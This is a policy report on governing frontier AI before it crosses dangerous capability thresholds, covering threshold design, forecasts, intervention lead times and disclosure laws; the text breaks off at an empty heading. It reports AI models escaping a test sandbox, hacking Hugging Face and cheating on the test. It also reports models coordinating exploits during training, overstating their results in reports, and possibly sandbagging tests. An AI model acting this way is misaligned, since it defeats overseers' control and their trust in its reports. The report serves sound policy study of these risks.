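# Policy interventions for the period before AI systems reach dangerous capability thresholds

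## Capability thresholds and the time before them

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which severe harm becomes possible unless new safeguards are in place. An example is the ability to help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Governments and AI companies use these thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Policies for the period before a threshold include anything governments and companies can do while no model has reached it, from inspecting what developers are building to negotiating international limits. These policies apply chiefly to frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones.

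The near-threshold period is the time when a particular capability threshold is close enough to plan for but no model has crossed it. This period differs for each threshold. By late 2026, developers reported that their best models had reached some thresholds but not others, though in at least one case outside reviewers doubted the developer's assessment. A government that failed to act before a model could break into well-defended computer systems unaided may still have time to act before one can replace the rare experts needed to create a new pathogen.

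Policymakers who act before AI systems reach a dangerous capability threshold must rely on incomplete evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Setting a threshold partly solves this problem, because a government or company can decide now what it will do once the evidence arrives.

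### Compute, risk and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) assigns a different use to each of the three quantities that regulators and companies can base a threshold on.

A compute threshold is set on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required notification above 10^26. Compute is the only measure that developers can calculate before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, which are themselves only a rough guide to harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use compute as a first filter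 to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Compute has probably become a less precise filter since they wrote because, as Bengio and colleagues report, a growing share of improvement comes from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

Risk thresholds are defined by the likelihood and size of harm. Older industries already use them. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk threshold lets a regulator compare cyberattacks and pathogens on one scale, and it stops a company from deciding after the tests that whatever it found was tolerable. But nobody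 can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as reliably as aviation engineers estimate the risk of aircraft failure, and a company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

Capability thresholds are a middle option between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. Evaluators can test a model's abilities far more easily than they can estimate how many people it will harm, and ability is a better guide to danger than compute. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds but derive them from risk. A regulator or company first states how much risk it will accept, for instance a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Analysts then map the pathways from a model's abilities to that harm and set the threshold at the level of ability where the risk would pass the limit.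 Koessler and colleagues observed that in 2024 companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause great harm and neglected how probable the harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or defences may have improved.

A usable threshold has to specify an actor as well as a harm, so deriving one also requires deciding whose abilities are in question. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. Instructions for an experiment may matter a great deal to a technically able insider with a laboratory but matter little to a novice without one.

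Experts agree on some questions about how to set thresholds, despite the technical difficulties. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 specialists to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and 166 took part in September and October 2024. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). Respondents strongly opposed leaving the task to AI companies alone (−1.43), leaned against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and favored panels that include both along with academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

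Respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model is too dangerous (1.20), but they disagreed more about whether to define some thresholds by compute than about anything else in the survey, and the average score for that proposal was only 0.28. Private-sector respondents leaned against using compute even to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents leaned in favour (0.79).

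Respondents' views on what should happen when a model crosses a capability threshold depended heavily on wording. They supported requiring extra safeguards (1.23) but only mildly supported using such thresholds to decide whether to pause development (0.50). Support for a pause rose to 0.83 where the company cannot provide adequate safeguards, and to 1.27 for "red lines", meaning abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Respondents also agreed that it remains unclear which safeguards are adequate at which level (1.13). The survey is better evidence about how to design thresholds than about where to set them. Respondents were not asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they answered before developers had reported the crossings of 2026.

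### Four dangers and where models stood in late 2026

Most thresholds concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, or loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most detailed ratings of any developers, but each follows its own safety framework, and their labels do not correspond. OpenAI grades a model "High" or, above that, "Critical". Anthropic writes a separate description for each level.

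OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated the frontier model Astra as Critical for cyberattack, the highest level on OpenAI's scale. A model earns that rating if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Expert testers had watched Astra build a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, received the same rating in November. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document of test results released with the model, reported no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

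For biological and chemical weapons, developers say that models have passed the threshold for helping with known weapons but not the one for new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon (level CB-1). To reach the next level, CB-2, a model must be able to replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this, and in November it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what test result would have counted as crossing the threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rating of High. SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release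 Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

Someone with a written protocol must still do laboratory work to produce a weapon. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 participants did the physical work, and AI made no significant difference to how many completed it. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak reassurance about those of late 2026.

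Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test further AI systems, is the most disputed case. It matters partly because it could bring every other threshold closer. According to the system card passage reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for "AI Self-Improvement". Anthropic held that its own models were below its threshold, and reported in its September system card for Opus 5.5 that internal measures showed no sustained AI-caused doubling in the pace of development.

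METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, is less sure. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their estimates. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. This implies that AI alone contributed a speed-up of about 1.7 or 1.8 times, just short of a doubling. But the overall estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check either view because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that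 METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could achieve full automation.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. In a limited case that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No developer has reported crossing a loss-of-control threshold. The danger is hard to express as a level of ability because it also depends on what a model tends to do, and OpenAI's November ratings do not include a separate grade for it. Anthropic instead judges the overall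 risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, and it raised that judgment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Their work addresses loss of control more directly than misuse because, as CSIS points out, a perfectly obedient model can still help a malicious user.

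### Why the time before a threshold is different

A model needs containment only once a developer has trained it, because an intruder can then steal its files, an employee can leak them, or the company can publish them. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot be recalled. Before training, a government has to influence only a handful of companies with very large computing facilities, but after publication it has to deal with everyone who holds a copy, and some developments cannot be undone by any later policy.

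The Hugging Face incident shows that the safer period ends earlier than many rules assume. The models did their damage during a test, before any release, so the period ends once a dangerous model exists, even if customers do not yet have access. OpenAI draws the same conclusion in *Path to Astra*, where it applies its safeguards against unauthorised model actions to internal development as well as to products.

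A developer can still act after a model crosses a threshold while it holds the only copies, but doing so interrupts work in progress. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident to harden its systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28.

AI systems may also cross these thresholds with little warning. In July 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement. In August it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and on September 1 it confirmed them. By mid-November it had a model at High in self-improvement. A legislature that began drafting a bill in July would almost certainly not have passed it before either threshold was crossed. Forecasters disagree about when systems will cross the remaining thresholds.

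### Which levers are deployable

A policy lever is an action by a government, or a binding or voluntary rule for companies, that changes how AI is built, released or used. A lever is deployable if the people responsible can use it with authority, staff and technology that they already have or can quickly obtain. How quickly they must obtain them depends on how soon the threshold will be reached. A measure that takes effect six months after the decision to use it is deployable if the danger is a year away, but not if it is eight weeks away.

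| Lever | What it does | Who can pull it | Rough set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Shows outsiders what developers have built | Developers, by granting access; governments, by law | Weeks for voluntary testing; a year or more for a new law |
| Advance commitments | Fix which safeguards follow which capability | Developers; legislatures and regulators | Weeks for a company rule; a year or more for a law |
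| Limited access | Reserves the most dangerous abilities for vetted users | Developers; governments with licensing powers | Days to weeks, if no one has published the weights |
| Emergency stop | Halts training or use of a model | Developers; governments with legal authority | Hours to days for a prepared developer; longer for a government without standing powers |
| Slowing | Moderates the pace of frontier development | Governments; companies acting together | Months to years |
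| International limits | Hold several countries to a shared ceiling | Governments jointly | Years |

The times given for laws and treaties are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Those for companies have some support from events in 2026. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished on November 13, whereas METR's deeper examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Three successive versions of Anthropic's voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, took effect between late April and early July. Companies can also loosen their commitments this quickly. Limited access is already routine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms, with Fable open to all users behind strong safeguards and Mythos reserved for organisations that pass a verification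 programme.

The ability to intervene does not ensure that anyone will use it. CSIS, drawing on one timeline of the Hugging Face incident, recounts that weeks before the incident, OpenAI's models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on impossible tasks. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the models had rebuilt their channel for coordinating. The company had the authority, staff and technology it needed to stop training for longer.

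## Estimating how much time is left

Most published forecasts are about broad milestones such as "superhuman AI", while policies address particular dangers, so a policymaker has to start the estimate from one specific capability. Evaluators then identify the lesser abilities a model would need first, test for them, and choose a result below the danger level to serve as a warning. Forecasters use the rate at which results improve to estimate a range of dates for when models will reach the danger level. The policymaker compares that range with how long each policy would need, from the decision to use it until it has its effect.

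### Precursor abilities

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes how to break a dangerous capability into parts. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, defines a precursory capability as a smaller "but for" skill, without which a model could not perform some more dangerous action. It arranges these skills on a gradient from basic abilities to "red lines". The break-in at Hugging Face involved a chain of such skills. According to CSIS, the models exploited an unknown flaw, raised their own access privileges and moved from system to system. An evaluator can test each skill separately, and the number a model already has roughly indicates how close it is to being able to carry out the whole attack.

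If a skill is necessary to cross the threshold, a well-run test showing that a model lacks it is strong evidence that there is still time. A positive result is weaker evidence of danger because the model may lack other necessary skills, although its user may have them. CSIS recounts that in August 2026 researchers used AI models trained on genomes to propose thousands of candidate bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. This plausibly brings a specialist laboratory closer to designing a new pathogen, but it does little for a novice, since the work also required experts, specially tuned models and extensive screening.

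Apollo wants developers to report precursors to government AI institutes as soon as they find them, before release. It also proposes that developers agree on a common list of precursors, starting in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The scheme gives useful warning only if models acquire the skills in a fairly predictable order, with some time between them.

### Indicators of automated AI research

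Automated AI research is harder to test for than a cyberattack because it covers many activities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, so the paper proposes 14 indicators that also draw on other evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Indicators | Main weakness |
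|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams; trials of whether oversight catches a model told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Staff surveys | Reported productivity gains; use of AI in high-stakes decisions | People judge their own productivity badly |
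| Operating records | How researchers divide their time; share of AI-produced work with defects; incidents of AI subverting research | Companies must first build the tracking systems |
| Company accounts | Number and performance of researchers; division of compute among activities; compute as a share of research spending; list of actions AI may take without approval | Figures can change for reasons other than automation |

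Chan and colleagues advise reading the indicators together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work rise, the need for oversight is growing faster than oversight is. Outsiders can estimate headcount and compute use from public sources. For sensitive figures, such as the number of subversion incidents, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

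Staff surveys cost little to run, but their results can be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Metrics also need thresholds at which somebody will act. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on productivity and on AI's role in their research, but neither has proposed values that would trigger limits. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its early-warning line for whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

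### Setting the alarm below the danger level

If the alarm is set at the danger level, the response will be late by the full time it takes to set up. The alarm has to be set far enough below that level to leave time for the interval between tests, for reviewing results and deciding, and for setting up the response. If the ability doubles every *d* months and these delays add up to *L* months, the alarm should be set at 2^(−L/d) times the danger level.

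The length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone is one way to estimate how much time is left. CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found that this length has been doubling every few months. Suppose that it doubles every four months, that the danger level is a task that takes a human expert 160 hours, that evaluators test every two months, and that officials need another two months to decide. If an intervention takes 12 months to set up, the total delay is 16 months, or four doublings, so officials should set the alarm at 10-hour tasks. If it takes 3 months to set up, they can set the alarm at about 48 hours.

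For a policy that takes 30 months to put in place, a test would have to trigger the warning when AI models can complete coding tasks that take an expert less than half an hour. Chan and colleagues note that by March 2026 the best model could already complete most coding tasks that take an expert 70 minutes. No test can therefore give timely warning for a policy as slow as a treaty, and governments have to start work on one from a forecast alone.

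A margin also shrinks if progress speeds up. If the doubling time falls to two months, the 10-hour alarm gives eight months of warning instead of 16. Testing and deciding take four of those months, which leaves four months for a lever that needs 12.

Measurement error calls for a further margin, as Anthropic's early-warning line illustrates. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Lorica reports that METR's own later estimate of the overall acceleration, about two, falls to 1.4 if the analysis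 includes other developers' models. With estimates this uncertain, a cautious rule would trigger the warning when the upper end of the range reaches the line, without waiting for the central estimate.

### Forecasts as of late 2026

On November 10, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" much earlier. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it entirely than keep a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think one will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks.

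The group's methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher. Its main model, fitted to METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, gives a median of February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of models' judgement about which research to pursue ("research taste") gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028. These dates fall within roughly 16 months of each other, but the methods share evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Lifland and colleagues say that the METR assessment influenced them more than any other source, and METR offered its split between AI and other causes only as a guess.

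The group's record in 2026 is another reason not to treat any one update as settled. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The dates moved only slightly in August, but even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied three months later.

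Estimating the time left is difficult partly because nobody knows which test result corresponds to the milestone. The group's model originally used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear what length would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. They came to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers, which measures how quickly the speed-up minus 1 doubles and extends that trend. If AI makes engineers three times as fast today and the excess over 1 doubles every five months, the speed-up will reach 17-fold in 15 months and 65-fold in 25 months. Choosing 65-fold instead of 17-fold as the end point therefore moves the forecast by ten months without any new data.

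Others, including the researcher Ege Erdil, expect a much longer wait. Chan and colleagues, citing earlier work by Erdil and a co-author, mention that scarce compute could slow progress, because automated researchers would still have to wait for it before running their experiments.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran an experiment that bears directly on this dispute. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the paper introducing it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, cut them off from the internet, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time to improve on a strong existing method.

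Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still fell short of its results. So did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

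The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. Still, other evidence is consistent with its result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a second experiment in which the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. In November, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

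These failures are compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and a company can speed up greatly when AI writes the code but people still decide what to try. AI may therefore reach a threshold defined as a speed-up well before one defined as full automation. The forecasters disagree mainly about how much time will pass between the two.

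### Comparing the dates with set-up times

A policy intervention that takes *s* months to set up will be ready in time if no model crosses the threshold during those months. If *F(s)* is the chance that a model crosses the threshold within *s* months, the chance that the intervention will be ready in time is 1 − *F(s)*.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of crossing the threshold by month 6, 50% by month 18 and 90% by month 48, and that the chance starts at zero and rises evenly between those dates. Month 12 is halfway between months 6 and 18, so the chance of crossing by then is 30%, and an intervention that takes 12 months has a 70% chance of being in force in time. The chance of crossing by month 30 is 66%, so a 30-month intervention has a 34% chance of being in force in time. A 3-month intervention has a 95% chance.

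Interventions that take longer to put in place often reduce risk more, so the policymaker also needs to estimate how much each would reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that restricting access takes 3 months and would remove 20% of the risk if ready in time, a domestic law takes 12 months and would remove 40%, and an international limit takes 30 months and would remove 80%. Multiplying each percentage by the chance that the intervention is ready in time gives its expected reduction in risk. The table repeats the calculation for an earlier and a later forecast.

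| Forecast (months by which the chance of crossing reaches 10%, 50% and 90%) | 3-month lever ready | 12-month lever ready | 30-month lever ready | Largest expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (3, 9, 24) | 90% | 42% | Under 10% | 3-month lever: 18% |
| Middle (6, 18, 48) | 95% | 70% | 34% | 12-month lever: 28% |
| Late (15, 75, 180) | 98% | 92% | 80% | 30-month lever: 64% |

The best single intervention is different for each forecast. On the middle forecast, the leading options are nearly tied, with the international limit having an expected reduction of 27%. A government can also start several interventions at once, relying on the quick ones for protection while it works on the slow ones.

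Delay most reduces the chance of being ready in time for interventions whose set-up would finish around when the threshold is most likely to arrive. If the government waits six months before deciding, the chance that the law, which takes 12 months to set up, is ready before the threshold falls from 70% to 50% on the middle forecast. For the intervention that takes 3 months, the chance falls only from 95% to 80%.

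A policymaker who cannot choose between forecasters should average their probabilities rather than their dates. With equal weight on the early and late forecasts, the 12-month law has a 67% chance of being ready in time. Averaging the two median dates gives 42 months, which makes the law look almost certain to be ready in time.

Based on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, a law that takes effect at the end of 2027 has a 35–65% chance of being in force before AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything.

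### How estimates fail

Many models now recognise tests. This does not prove that they behave differently when tested, but Chan and colleagues warn that frontier models do adjust their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, so tests may understate misbehaviour in real use. A model cannot fake a working exploit, but it could fail on purpose to hide an ability, which makes a failed test of a precursor skill less reassuring. Monitoring models at work may not make up for these limits of testing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports pre-release tests which indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

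Weak elicitation, where a test fails to draw out a model's best performance, also makes danger look further away. CSIS notes that results vary substantially with the prompts, tools, time and expertise that testers supply. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 research runs across 18 models. Each run used eight high-end AI chips, and some lasted up to eight days. By its account, OpenAI's comparable test of GPT-5.6 Sol used a single chip for less than a day, and Anthropic's ran on ordinary processors. A result from a small test is best read as a lower limit on what the model can do.

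Gains can also come faster than any trend implied, as the AI Futures Project found in November. Evaluators may miss a jump because their tests have become too easy. Chan and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.6, which reached the ceiling on all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvement.

Outsiders usually see a model only near its release, when the company may already have been using it internally for months. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Even METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic did not include unrestricted access to unreleased models. An estimate based on public models should therefore assume that the frontier is some months ahead of them.

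Some errors make danger look closer than it is. Test questions can leak into training data, and employees may overrate how much AI helps them. The inflated reports in Epoch's experiment would have misled anyone who accepted them without checking.

### Acting early and the cost of false alarms

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may be unable to recognise the point after which they can no longer restrain AI development. They should therefore act conservatively rather than wait for a clear signal, which may come too late. The recommended measures would preserve the option of restraint with relatively little sacrifice today, while several of the developments that would remove that option are almost impossible to reverse.

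But acting on a false alarm can also do harm by delaying useful products, using up political support and making the next warning less credible. Chan and colleagues add that rapid progress may push officials into hasty restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. There is little direct evidence on how large these harms are for AI, but simple arithmetic shows which measures are worth taking despite them.

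On the middle forecast, the chance of crossing the threshold within 12 months is 30%. Suppose an alarm goes off in 80% of cases where a crossing is coming and 20% of cases where it is not. In 100 such situations, there would be 24 correct alarms and 14 false ones, so 37% of alarms would be false. A measure would then be worth taking after an alarm if its downsides were less than about 63% of the harm it would prevent in a real crossing.

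In the other 62 situations no alarm would sound, but six of them would still end in a crossing. The risk when a test raises no alarm is therefore about 10%, which is enough to justify any measure whose downsides are less than a tenth as large as the harm it would prevent. Inspections and legal preparation may well meet that standard before any alarm. A long halt to frontier development would need much stronger evidence, unless the harm were so large that a 10% risk of it outweighed the downsides of the halt.

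## Finding out what developers have built

A government cannot restrict, stop or slow a model that it does not know exists. Companies build some models that they never release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to offer to the public (OpenAI, 2026). A rule that takes effect only at release would not have covered it.

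Outsiders therefore need to know what the best unreleased models can do and which safeguards apply during training and testing. This information also improves the forecasts that policy choices depend on, and collecting it is a small burden compared with restricting development.

### Instruments, from least to most intrusive

The least intrusive way to find out what developers have built is through the documents they publish. A developer describes how it will assess and reduce severe risks in a safety framework, then reports what it found in a risk report or system card. The developer decides what to test and what to publish, so these documents are most useful when an outsider has seen the material behind them. METR could question Anthropic's account of its early-warning threshold because METR had read the private version of the August risk report, along with much other unpublished data.

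Incident reports add evidence of what models have done. They depend on the developer noticing an incident and on whether it meets the rule's definition, but one report can prompt others. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure, and halted all cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts suggesting that models might have reached the internet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by late September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had also disclosed an incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such behaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation.

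Whistleblower protection can help expose problems that a company has noticed but not reported, but only if an employee has seen the problem, understands it and trusts the law enough to speak. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. So some staff were worried well before the public knew of any problem.

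An outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company describes. The auditor can examine internal systems as well as products, but only at intervals and only if the contract covers them.

Government institutes such as Britain's AISI test frontier models directly. They can compare models from several companies and draw on classified knowledge of weapons. PPC Land reports that a June 2026 executive order in the United States set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, 17 months after President Trump revoked an order that had made some disclosure compulsory. Tests just before release don't cover the preceding months, when developers are already using the models internally.

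The most intrusive instrument is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the job as checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess training processes as well as finished models. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An evaluator present during training may notice a problem before the company has classified it as an incident.

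### What the law requires

| Law | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; send the state summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
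| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

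California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law places its heaviest duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must explain how they handle catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes that an AI system commits autonomously, or loss of control.

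The law also covers models that no customer has used. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The public will see little of what developers report. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain incident reports through a records request, and that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. The office will begin publishing summary reports in 2027. The state may also pass incident reports to the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

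SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Under the law, loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if their behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

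SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who happens to see a model misbehave may not be covered.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a millionth of that amount. A lawsuit by the attorney general would probably hurt the company's reputation more than its finances.

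New York's RAISE Act, in the form the governor approved in December 2025, follows California's approach but sets a much shorter deadline and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a third from Illinois, which also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

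The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through appointed experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. Its fines increase with the developer's turnover. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a prototype it never intends to sell, the kind of model that caused the trouble in July.

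The United States has no equivalent federal law. In June 2026, Republican Representative Obernolte and Democratic Representative Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. The same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for writing recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026). The White House has its own legislative framework, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed as a proposal in July. Congress had not enacted any of them by early December.

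### The White House Accord

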